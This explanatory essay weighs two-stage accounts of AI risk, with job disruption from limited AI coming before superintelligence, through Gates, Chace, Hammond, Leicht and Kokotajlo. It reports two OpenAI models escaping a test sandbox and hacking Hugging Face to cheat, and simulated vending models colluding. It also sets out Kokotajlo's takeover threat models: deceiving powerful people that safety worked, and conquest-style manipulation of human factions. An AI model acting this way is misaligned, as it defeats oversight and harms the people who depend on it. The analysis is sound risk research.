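# Two-stage accounts of AI risk: economic disruption from narrow AI first, superintelligence later

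## Narrow AI, superintelligence and takeoff

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm in two stages. First, systems that fall short of general human ability take over enough work to disrupt jobs, pay and whole industries. Later, AI far more capable than any person threatens human control of the world, or human survival. Bill Gates gave a short version of this account in 2015. Other versions differ in what they expect at each stage and in how much time they expect between the two.

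In all two-stage accounts, economic disruption comes first and superintelligence later. Whether that order is right depends a good deal on what "AI", "disruption" and "takeoff" mean, since each word covers several things that can happen separately.

### Narrow, general-purpose and general

Narrow AI matches or beats people at some kinds of task but not at most. Chess programs are the clearest example, since the best ones beat every human player but can do nothing else. "Narrow" therefore refers to the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them.

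A general-purpose model is a single trained system that people use for many kinds of task, with uneven results. The main examples are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce and work with language. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts, defines general-purpose AI as AI "that can perform a wide variety of tasks". This definition requires breadth but no particular level of skill.

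Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Some compare the AI with a typical worker and some with the best expert, while others depend on whether it can pursue its own goals or automate AI research. Forecasts vary greatly with the wording. In a 2023 survey that the RAND report cites, AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

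Definitions of AGI based on tasks are the easiest to connect with jobs. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) defines AGI as any AI that can perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He counts as a cognitive task any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely, so even a plumber's work includes some. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people in nearly every cognitive field, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays.

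A driving system is harder to classify as narrow than a chess program. It does one job, but that job requires vision, some prediction of what strangers will do, knowledge of traffic law, and a sensible response to a police officer directing cars around a burst pipe. It still counts as narrow because these abilities don't equip it for unrelated work, such as preparing a tax return. A narrow system can matter a lot to an economy if millions of people do its one task for a living. Davidson thought that a few one-off successes of this kind, with driving as his example, could account for 5 percent of all cognitive work by value.

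Language models fit the scheme much less well. They now prove theorems that professional mathematicians could not, but one has had great trouble running a gift shop in San Francisco. The startup Andon Labs leased the shop and handed it to an AI agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna got $100,000, a company card and the instruction to make a profit, then picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had made no profit by August. It had also written an attendance policy and lost track of it, and it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. A month later $60,000 remained, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to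 San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna also repeatedly asked a clerk to pick up an electrical cover in the floor, which it had mistaken for a loose coaster.

This is weaker evidence of a gap than it looks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not one of the models that proved the famous theorems, and plenty of new shops with human managers lose money too. Language models have also quickly become better at running businesses. When Anthropic let an earlier Claude model run a small shop in its office in 2025, the model lost money and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Later that year, newer models largely stopped making a loss, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The improvement probably came partly from better models and partly from simpler changes to the setup. The model could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery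 times before answering a request. People still stocked the shelves and helped the model avoid mistakes, once by pointing out that an onion contract it was about to make would break a 1958 US law.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder, Lukas Petersson, thought the problem of running a vending machine with AI was more or less solved. "I don't actually think humans can do much better", he said, as reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Shops and cafés, which involve contractors, baristas and city regulators, remained harder. Simulations give a more favourable picture, but they leave out problems such as staff turning up late. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished one simulated year of competing vending machines with an average balance of $11,182, the highest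 of three models.

Writers on AI disagree about whether current language models are narrow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that most experts class ChatGPT as narrow, alongside Siri and Alexa, and defines a narrow system as one that performs "a single narrow function". That definition does not fit a model that drafts contracts, code and proofs. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) also calls today's language models narrow, but it rejects the textbook definition. It argues that calling them narrow because they only handle language makes the idea of a single domain meaningless, while calling them general because they do many things with language erases the distinction between narrow and general. By contrast, according to *Pathways to AGI*, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind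 of AGI, because Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. Her argument uses one skill to support a claim about nearly all of them.

Generality can be treated as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a proposal by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel to replace the split between "narrow" and "general" AI with five levels, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. This is an improvement, but a single scale still hides how uneven language models' abilities are. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) tested models in ten areas of human cognition and gave GPT-4, from 2023, a total of 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, a total of 57 percent. They call the models' abilities "jagged" because they are strong in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but very weak in long-term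 memory. Such a system can pass a demanding exam but forget its own attendance policy. The scores are out of date for the models of late 2026, though Luna's lapse suggests that some of the unevenness remains.

"Narrow AI first, superintelligence later" is therefore an awkward way to describe the two-stage picture. Most of the current worry about jobs concerns language models. A first stage limited to single-function programs leaves them out, and if they count as general, a first stage that includes them is no longer about narrow AI. The type of system also doesn't determine what it can replace. Davidson notes that his AGI could be one generally capable system or many narrow ones working together. A firm that replaced its whole staff with a hundred specialised programs would have automated their work as thoroughly as one that used a single general system.

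The two-stage account is clearer as a claim about abilities, that AI will be able to do enough paid work, reliably and cheaply enough, to upset the economy before it is able to take control from people. This claim could be false because AI abilities are uneven, and the dangerous ones might come first. For example, a model might do excellent AI research and still be unable to run a gift shop. Some harms also fit neither stage. Sarma and colleagues warn that systems that fall short of AGI under any definition might pose significant risks in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion.

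### Four kinds of economic disruption

"Economic disruption" is just as loose a term, and people use it for at least four things. The first is displacement, in which machines take over particular jobs or tasks and the workers may then find other work. The second is lasting technological unemployment, a sustained rise in joblessness because machines leave many people no work worth paying for. The third is that people keep their jobs but earn lower wages or a smaller share of total income. The fourth is faster growth, which most people would welcome, although a sudden jump can also unsettle an economy.

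Narrow AI, superintelligence and takeoff can each happen without the others. In a hypothetical town, 100 workers earn $50,000 each, or $5 million together, and the owners of the town's firms receive another $2.5 million. The town has ten bookkeepers, and a new program can do bookkeeping.

Suppose the firms buy the program from a supplier elsewhere for almost what the bookkeepers cost, and the ten bookkeepers soon find other jobs at their old pay. The program has displaced workers without causing lasting unemployment or changing wages. The town is no richer, because what the ten now produce is worth roughly what the program costs.

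Now suppose that the bookkeepers keep their jobs, but ten school-leavers look for their first ones. The firms have new work and give it to the program, which costs slightly less than the minimum wage. The school-leavers never find work, so unemployment rises permanently even though no one has lost a job. The value of the new work goes to the program's supplier, so wages and profits in the town do not change.

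Pay can fall even if no firm ever buys the program, as long as firms could buy it. The ten bookkeepers each accept a pay cut to $40,000 to keep their jobs, and $100,000 a year moves from wages to profits. The same people do the same work, and the town produces as much as before.

The program could produce growth alone if it did something that nobody in the town used to do, such as finding faults in factory machines before they break. Output would rise faster, wages and profits would rise in proportion, and the bookkeepers would keep working.

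Workers can also earn more while their share of income falls. If the town's total income doubled to $15 million while every wage rose by a tenth, the workers' share would drop from two thirds to a little over one third.

Displacement, unemployment and lower pay are mixed together in real economies, and evidence of one can be easily mistaken for evidence of another. A count of layoffs measures displacement but does not show whether the people laid off stayed out of work. A steady unemployment rate does not show that their new jobs pay as well as the old ones did.

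### Two meanings of takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI of limited ability to AI far more capable than people, but authors define its start and end differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson uses it for an earlier period, from AI that could have a massive economic impact to AGI. He measures this period by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, where "readily" means that firms would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. He chose this period because he thinks the bigger disagreement is about how quickly AI will go from hugely important but below human level to human level. He also considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, but saw the drawback that AI's abilities might grow explosively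 while bottlenecks limited or delayed the effect on output.

Even specialists mix up the two senses of takeoff. Sarma and colleagues describe Davidson's model as a model of "the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems", which is the interval Bostrom means by the term.

The two-stage picture depends mostly on Davidson's interval, because its first stage has to happen then. If AI takes twenty years to get from economically important to fully general, there is time for industries to change and for people to lose work while AGI is still some way off. One year would leave little time for either. Bostrom's interval, from AGI to superintelligence, could be as short as a week and the picture could still hold, provided the period before AGI had been long and disruptive. If Bostrom's interval were long, economic upheaval could also happen during it. The upheaval would still come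 before superintelligence, but AGI would have caused it rather than narrow AI.

Both senses concern what AI could do, and workplaces may take much longer to change. Deployment lag is the time between an AI ability existing and its having a given effect on the world. The lag depends on the effect. Sarma and colleagues recount that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, while factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. They add that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. If both were right, that would count against the two-stage account, because the disruption it expects before AGI would come fifteen years after it.

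The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer do much to prevent an AI catastrophe, and it may come well before the catastrophe. Davidson believes that once AI could replace all human cognitive work, some AI would very likely be able to disempower humanity permanently "if it wanted to". If that AI did not want to, people might still have time to act. Economic disruption can serve as a warning of the second stage only if it arrives before the point of no return.

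## Versions of the two-stage picture and what each claims

### Four versions

Gates gave his version in January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him whether AI was a threat. He answered that machines would first "do a lot of jobs for us" without being superintelligent, which he thought "should be positive if we manage it well". They would become intelligent enough to be a worry "a few decades after that". Crowe (2015), in *Bill Gates*, notes that Microsoft's head of research, Eric Horvitz, had said that same week that he did not expect people to lose control of AI.

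In Bill Gates's version, the first stage is barely a harm. He told the news site Re/code that AI brought "two different threat models", as quoted in Business Insider's *Bill Gates thinks super machines could eventually become smarter than humans*. He thought the problem of machines replacing workers ought to be solvable because they make a society richer, though the speed of the change bothered him. He had no such answer for AI more intelligent than people, and he wanted to talk to anyone who thought they had one. He did not suggest that handling the jobs problem badly would make the superintelligence problem worse.

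In *Two Singularities*, the British AI writer Calum Chace (2015) called the first stage the "economic singularity" and the second the technological singularity. The economic singularity comes when machines do so much of the work that capitalism no longer suits the resulting world. The technological singularity, as most people use the phrase, comes well after that, when the first AGI becomes superintelligent and starts changing the world too much and too fast for people to follow. Chace expected automation to destroy jobs on a large scale within three decades, and superintelligence to arrive "quite likely this century". He thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not be enough. He feared that a small minority would own most of the wealth, be the only people still economically active, and be tempted to split off from everyone else. With enough technology, they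 could do so mentally and physically as well as financially.

In a post about his next book, *The Economic Singularity* (Chace 2016), Chace explained why he expected mass unemployment. He argued that machines already recognised faces better than people did and were catching up in speech and language, the abilities most service jobs depend on. Machines would lack empathy, but they could fake it well enough for most customers. To those who expect new kinds of jobs to appear, he replied that 90 percent of Americans work in occupations that already existed in 1900. This figure supports his forecast less than he wanted. Farming has lost most of its American workers since 1900, and if nearly all of their descendants found work in old occupations, an economy can absorb displaced workers without inventing new ones. The economist Robin Hanson has also criticised Chace's forecast.

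Chace's first stage requires AI and robots that can do anything people do for money. Such machines would come close to meeting Davidson's definition of AGI. Chace nevertheless seems to place them before AGI, because he thinks real empathy would probably require a conscious AGI.

The economist Samuel Hammond doubts that superintelligence is the main danger. In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, he predicts "societal destabilization and potential state collapse" when AI compresses 5,000 years of economic history into a couple of months. This would happen because, once AI is better than every human expert, its owners could run billions of copies as workers.

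Hammond appeals here to the Solow model, a standard model of economic growth in which output depends on labour and on capital, such as buildings and machines. Doubling both doubles output. In the usual form of the model, where two thirds of income goes to labour, doubling labour alone raises output by a factor of only 2^(2/3), or about 59 percent, and pay per worker falls by about a fifth. Billions of artificial workers would therefore soon run short of capital, which is why Hammond writes that it will be the limiting factor.

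He adds that AI can begin "steamrolling existing institutions" before it reaches human level, and that people will need those institutions to manage whatever comes later. He concludes that nobody will develop superintelligence until the economic upheaval is well under way. That doesn't follow, because AI below human level might be able to upset institutions but not do so before superintelligence arrives. The order also depends on whether firms adopt AI faster than researchers improve it. And AI that beats every human expert is already close to superintelligence, so superintelligence could arrive in the same months that billions of copies of that AI flood the economy.

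In *AI & Jobs*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that two camps who think they disagree are describing different periods. One camp expects AI to resemble earlier waves of automation, which destroyed some jobs and created others. The other expects AI to leave most people with no economic role. Leicht thinks ordinary automation will come first and general displacement later.

During ordinary automation, AI does some tasks in a narrow field better or more cheaply than people, but it still needs people to manage it and to do the parts of the job it can't. Workers move to those parts or to other fields. Cheaper software increases demand for software, and services that still depend on people become better paid by comparison. General displacement begins once AI agents are autonomous enough to leave people nothing to do in a field, and general enough that the people who lose their work have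 few other fields to go to. A software engineer who directs a swarm of agents is still part of ordinary automation. A firm made up entirely of agents that sells finished software is part of general displacement if similar firms are taking over most other industries too. Computing keeps getting cheaper and wages can fall only so far, so employers have less and less reason to hire people.

Leicht suspects that "perhaps five years" will separate the two stages, though he refers readers to other people's forecasts for a better estimate. Many kinds of work are hard to train AI on, because they have no clear measure of success and developers must build expensive practice environments for them. Physical work is slower to automate. He also expects voters to resist automation, which would keep some people in jobs that no longer need doing.

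General displacement is still an economic harm. People would lose political power as well as income, since workers whom nobody needs cannot threaten to strike, but this could happen without AI seizing power or disobeying anyone. Leicht's two-stage account is therefore about jobs, and it leaves open when, or whether, AI threatens human control. A takeover could follow general displacement, or it could happen during the preceding five years if AI became dangerous in some other way while it was still poor at tasks such as plumbing.

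### Gates in 2026

By August 2026 Gates was much more worried about jobs. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) calls for a plan to make sure that the good outweighs the bad. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version, he predicts that many jobs will "disappear forever". He argues that earlier technologies created new work that required human thought, whereas AI can replace the thought itself. In an interview carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him that year by becoming in some sense a better programmer than he was.

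One sentence in the essay seems to directly reverse Gates's 2015 position. He wishes the world could have the benefits of AI quickly and put off the problems, "but the benefits and problems are arriving at the same time". But this is about when benefits arrive relative to problems, so he could believe it and still expect job losses long before any loss of control. He was also inconsistent about the timing, since Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* quotes him as saying that the good effects are coming "a bit slowly" while the bad ones, except for robots, are "imminent".

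Gates writes little in the essay about AI beyond human control. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, lists the main dangers he names as job losses, better-equipped criminals and harm to children's development. Gates raises loss of control under the heading about criminals and other bad actors, where he warns that AI will help people "(and perhaps AIs)" to do more harm. He writes that AI systems "occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend", and that "eventually" people will not be the only ones able to do harm with AI. NBC Palm Springs (2026) quotes a blunter line, that more powerful models "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control". Both passages put the serious danger in the future, but neither gives a timeframe like the "few decades" of 2015.

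Gates went further in interviews. He told GeekWire that people in AI had for years named thresholds at which the industry should stop and think, including AI that makes it easier to build a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack, AI that wipes out large numbers of jobs, and AI that its makers cannot control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds", he said. He had expected loss of control to be "many years" away, but according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates in his own words* he now believed that "we're seeing lack of control". He named no incident in the essay, but Pringle recounts a recent one that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which two of its models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

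A month later he sounded calmer again. "There is not a current risk of these AIs getting completely out of control", he told NBC, as Tilo (2026) reports in *Bill Gates calls for government safeguards on AI development*. He saw bad people using AI as the urgent problem. The word "completely" probably reconciles these statements. A model that escapes from a test is out of control for a while, but its makers can still switch it off. Gates seems to think that episodes like this have begun at about the same time as the job losses, and that a permanent loss of control, if it comes, is still some way off. If so, his old order, with economic disruption first and loss of control later, now applies only to the worst outcomes.

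### Order, sufficiency, gap and dependence

The two-stage picture combines four claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. The order claim is that economic disruption comes before superintelligence and its harms. The sufficiency claim is that AI of limited ability is enough to cause the disruption. The gap claim is that the interval between the stages is long enough for people to act. The dependence claim is that how the first stage goes affects how the second turns out.

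The claim that limited AI is enough to disrupt the economy is easy to confuse with the claim that the disruption will come before superintelligence, but either can be true without the other. If the deployment lag is long, a laboratory could build superintelligence before firms have reorganised around limited AI. Limited AI would still be enough to disrupt the economy, but the disruption would come second. If instead nothing short of AGI disrupts the economy, and superintelligence arrives ten years after AGI, the economic harm still comes first, but limited AI did not cause it.

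The time between the stages and how much the second depends on the first can also vary independently. In Gates's 2015 version, the stages are decades apart and largely unrelated. In Hammond's version, everything depends on the first stage, which may last only months.

| Version | Order | Sufficiency | Gap | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes, "a few decades" | Not claimed |
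| Gates, 2026 | Only for a complete loss of control | Yes | Not claimed | Implied: build institutions before a crisis |
| Chace | Yes | Yes, though the AI is close to AGI | Yes, but with no figure | Not claimed |
| Hammond | Yes | Yes | No, the stages may overlap | Yes, through weakened institutions |
| Leicht | Yes, between two kinds of job loss | For ordinary automation only | Yes, perhaps five years | Yes, through politics and credibility |

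These authors disagree about sufficiency more than the table suggests, because they have very different disruptions in mind. Leicht thinks limited AI will cause the sort of displacement that economies have coped with before, while Hammond thinks it will start to break governments. Evidence that some bookkeepers have lost their jobs to AI would support Leicht's version of the claim but give very little support to Hammond's.

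### How the first stage could shape the second

The claim that the second stage depends on the first matters most to anyone deciding what to do now. If the stages were independent, people who worry about superintelligence could leave job losses to labour ministries. Hammond thinks this would be a serious mistake. If people bungle the invention of superintelligence, he writes, it will probably be "because we bungled the adaptation to sub-superintelligence". The earlier shock would have worn out courts, legislatures and regulators just before they had to deal with superintelligence.

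His commentary gives no evidence for this, and the historical record is mixed. The Great Depression put about a quarter of American workers out of work, and the federal government emerged with new agencies, a pension system and far more power over banks. In Germany, the same slump helped to destroy a democracy. Even the successful American response took years, while governments in Hammond's scenario would have months. Some of the bodies that would matter in the second stage, such as those that test AI models, do quite different work from an unemployment office, so a jobs crisis would affect them mainly by taking up the time and money of the legislature they rely on.

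Gates shares some of Hammond's concern. In the abridged essay, he wants governments to start building new institutions "before the disruption forces governments into crisis mode", and he expects the work to take years. He also warns that competition will make it harder for the leading AI countries to cooperate later.

Leicht points out that a mild first stage would cause a different problem. If ordinary automation comes first, employment will hold up and the economy will grow, as the optimists said, and people who warned of general displacement will look foolish just when governments most need to prepare for it. He thinks AI safety advocates have already lost credibility in a similar way, by exaggerating the medium-term risk of people misusing AI, which did not appear when they predicted.

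A made-up example shows how a fair-minded official could go wrong. She gives a 40 percent chance to ordinary automation with nothing after it, 30 percent to Leicht's sequence, and 30 percent to immediate mass displacement. She thinks a few mild years are 90 percent likely under either of the first two, but only 10 percent likely under the third. If the mild years then happen, Bayes' rule changes the three chances to about 55, 41 and 5 percent. Leicht's sequence has become more likely, because mild years were likely under it. But if she groups it with immediate mass displacement because both involve warnings of mass displacement, their combined chance falls from 60 percent to 45, and she may stop listening to everyone who gave such warnings.

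Leicht proposes announcing the sequence in advance, so that a quiet start counts in favour of the people who predicted it. But the mild years in the example don't distinguish his view from the view that AI will bring only ordinary automation, since both predicted them equally well. He therefore also wants government statisticians and AI companies to provide better data on automation, so that officials can spot general displacement as it begins.

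His argument applies less well to warnings of a takeover. A careful official would see that mild job losses are some evidence about later job losses but very poor evidence about whether a superintelligent system would obey people. But officials are busy, and they may stop listening to someone who has spent years predicting catastrophe from AI, whatever kind of catastrophe it was.

Many people hope instead that early disruption will serve as a warning. On this view, voters who have seen AI take their neighbours' jobs will make governments control it before it becomes far more dangerous. This would require a first stage severe enough to alarm people but mild enough to leave governments able to respond. Leicht suspects that even mild disruption could weaken that ability. He expects it to help populists take over the debate, and he fears that if the parties split over AI and jobs, they will stay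 split when the harder decisions arrive.

People would also have to draw the right lesson from the disruption. A bookkeeper who loses her job to a program learns that it can keep books, but she gets no new reason to think it might deceive its makers or resist being switched off. The break-in at Hugging Face, which put hardly anyone out of work, is a much better warning of that kind of behavior.

Survey evidence suggests that job losses would at least get people's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a survey that tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and about children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) did worst in every demographic group. So public anger about jobs could be a powerful force, but the people who feel it will mostly ask for job protection.

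Some critics worry that warnings about the second stage could make the first one worse by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening. The editors of *Nature* told readers in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* quotes their editorial to argue against it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate harms and a third only about benefits,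 while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the rise in the third experiment was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

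The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger, their ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated immediate harms as more likely in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.07 points, but neither difference was significant after correction.

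Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, but surprisingly rated the two about equal in impact. Either they did not consider existential outcomes worse, or a ten-point scale is a poor way to compare harms as different in size as algorithmic bias and the end of humanity.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites them to support the broader claim in its title. But much of the critics' complaint is about money, research and regulators' time, which are limited even if people's concern is not. A parliament that passes only one AI bill, on catastrophic risk, may leave job losses unaddressed even if its voters care about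 both. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions right after people read the headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect.

Whether political action on one stage helps with the other may depend more on the policy than on public opinion. Gates proposes a tax on robots and on AI use, which would slow the replacement of workers a little and raise money for those who lose their jobs. The tax would do little to reveal a model working against its makers. He also wants compulsory monitoring of AI to catch criminals, and he told NBC that this is "exactly the monitoring you want" if an AI starts doing harm by itself.

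## The conditions under which economic disruption comes first

An AI system does not upset an economy on the day a laboratory finishes it, and a dangerous one may not do its harm that day either. The order of the two stages therefore depends on four quantities. E is the year in which AI able to disrupt the economy first exists, and D is the year in which AI able to take control from people first exists. The economic lag, L_E, is the time from E to the disruption. The danger lag, L_D, is the time from D to the point of no return. Disruption comes first only if

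E + L_E < D + L_D

or, rearranged,

D − E > L_E − L_D

In words, the gap between the two abilities must be longer than the economic lag minus the danger lag.

Suppose the economic ability arrives in 2027, the dangerous ability in 2030, and the danger lag is one year, so people lose control of the outcome in 2031. If the economic lag is two years, disruption comes in 2029, two years before the loss of control. If it is four years, both come in 2031. If it is six years, disruption comes in 2033, two years after the loss of control, because the lags differ by five years while the abilities arrive only three years apart. The economic ability comes first in all three cases, so the order in which laboratories develop the abilities doesn't determine the order in which the harms arrive.

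To serve as a warning, economic disruption must come before the point of no return, not just before the takeover itself. Daniel Kokotajlo argues for dating the danger by the point of no return in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) and gives three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still locked in its developer's laboratory, but nobody knows how to make such systems safe and rivals are about to release their own. In another, weak and narrow AIs are spreading through the economy and earning so much that nobody can win a political fight to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments cannot take the risk seriously.

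In the last two examples, people lose their chance before any AI could take control by itself, so the danger lag is negative. With a lag of minus two years, the point of no return in the numbers above would come in 2028, and disruption would come first only if it followed the economic ability within a year. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence gradually, over years. Then the danger would have no single date, and disruption could arrive when they have lost half their influence.

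### Kokotajlo's case against growth as a clock

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that the point of no return could easily come before AI raises world economic growth to roughly 9 percent a year or more, about three times the usual rate. He was responding to people who used economic growth to judge how close powerful AI was, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who measured takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. Some people had told Kokotajlo that AI powerful enough to transform the economy must be at least five years away, because otherwise growth would already have sped up.

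Kokotajlo's reasoning has the same parts as the inequality. Some set of AI abilities will speed up growth after a lag, and some set will cause a point of no return after a lag. Anyone who expects the two effects to happen at about the same time has to show that the abilities are closely related and the lags similar. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could show this, and listed ways the point of no return might come first.

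Several of them shrink or reverse the gap between the abilities. The skills that matter might all arrive together, so that AI goes quickly from doing everything badly and expensively to doing everything well and cheaply. The gap would then be close to zero, and whichever effect had the shorter lag would come first. Or the skills needed to win at politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up a whole economy.

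An AI might only need to neutralise its opposition, rather than win at politics in the usual sense. Kokotajlo described that opposition in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. An AI produced by a faulty safety method would only have to convince powerful people that the method had worked, and many respected humans would already be saying so. A company that dismissed the risks could use obedient AI to win the same argument. Persuasion tools could also have the same effect unintentionally, by making people worse at reasoning together.

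Causing a catastrophe might also be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo wrote that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could noticeably accelerate the world economy. "Dozens" looks too high, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and it is doubtful that even a full nuclear war would end humanity. Unlike the other scenarios, this one doesn't require superintelligence. If people used limited AI to make a plague that killed nearly everyone, the two-stage picture would be wrong about which kind of AI does the most harm, as well as about the order.

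The economic lag is longer in other scenarios. Firms may have to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with established companies, which takes years. Regulation may keep AI out of large parts of the economy until the AI is powerful enough to get around the rules, a possibility that Kokotajlo credits to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a cold war between great powers, governments might hoard the best AI instead of selling it.

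Price could have the same effect. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and an AI has to cost less than a worker to replace one. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. That is far too expensive for bookkeeping, but a political faction that wanted to run a country might be willing to pay it.

He ties the list together with what he calls a sketch of a fork argument, which turns on whether the important skills arrive together. If they do, takeoff is fast, and growth speeds up only after the point of no return. If they don't, the skills that cause growth could come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth is a poor guide in that case too.

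The fork is a good argument against using growth to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but it doesn't settle whether economic disruption comes first. If AI gains the skills separately, the economic ones may come first by many years. Even if the skills arrive together, disruption could still come first. Kokotajlo himself describes a period when AI does everything badly, and firms might start replacing people then if the work were cheap enough.

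In the essay, Kokotajlo called the point of no return "reasonably likely" to come before faster growth, but accepted that it might come at the same time or years later. In a review of the essay about a year later, he wrote that it "probably" would come first. He also thought that most of the risk from AI lay in scenarios of that kind.

Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not convinced and expected AI products to have far shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could then put each generation to work, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one appeared. In the example above, this would shorten the economic lag from six years to two, which is enough to reverse the order. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but kept his position, and neither had data on how quickly firms would adopt AI as capable as the kind they were discussing.

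### The conquest of the Americas and the Indian Ocean

Kokotajlo's historical evidence is that Europeans conquered much of the world before world growth sped up. The Industrial Revolution conventionally begins in 1760, but he dates the real rise in growth to about 1850. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. He thinks that by then the peoples they had conquered or hemmed in could do little to change which cultures would dominate.

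Kokotajlo (2020) describes three strikingly fast early conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. He took the Aztec emperor hostage, had to fight his way out of the capital, and came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had taken a string of ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean.

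None of the European conquerors had an overwhelming advantage in technology, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that skill in strategy and diplomacy, learned from earlier conquests, explains the rest of their success. He infers that an AI might take over with modestly better technology and cunning, by finding human allies and turning factions against each other. He notes that he is not a historian.

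After readers pointed to the role of disease, he added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. If the caveat were true, an AI might need a crisis before it could take over, and economic disruption could supply one. Pizarro's conquest fits the caveat well, since the Incas were suffering a civil war and an epidemic when he arrived. Smallpox also spread through Mexico during the war with Cortés. But Afonso succeeded without plague or civil war among his enemies, so chaos was not always necessary.

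The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because world growth is an average and growth in the leading countries had already sped up by 1700. Figures from the Maddison Project, a collection of historical economic statistics, put the population of what is now the United Kingdom at 2 million in the year 1000, 3.9 million in 1500 and 8.6 million in 1700. Population grew about 0.14 percent a year in the first period and 0.39 percent in the second. Population is only a rough guide to output, but before industry the two tended to move together. A change would therefore have been visible in Britain before 1700, though not before Cortés. Kokotajlo has said he takes seriously an objection that Christiano raised to the historical case.

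Faster growth in that period may not have come from new technology either. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which examines long-run growth models, concludes that one of them probably overstates innovation's role before modern times. It also finds that the model may stop predicting explosive growth if researchers estimate a key parameter from more recent data.

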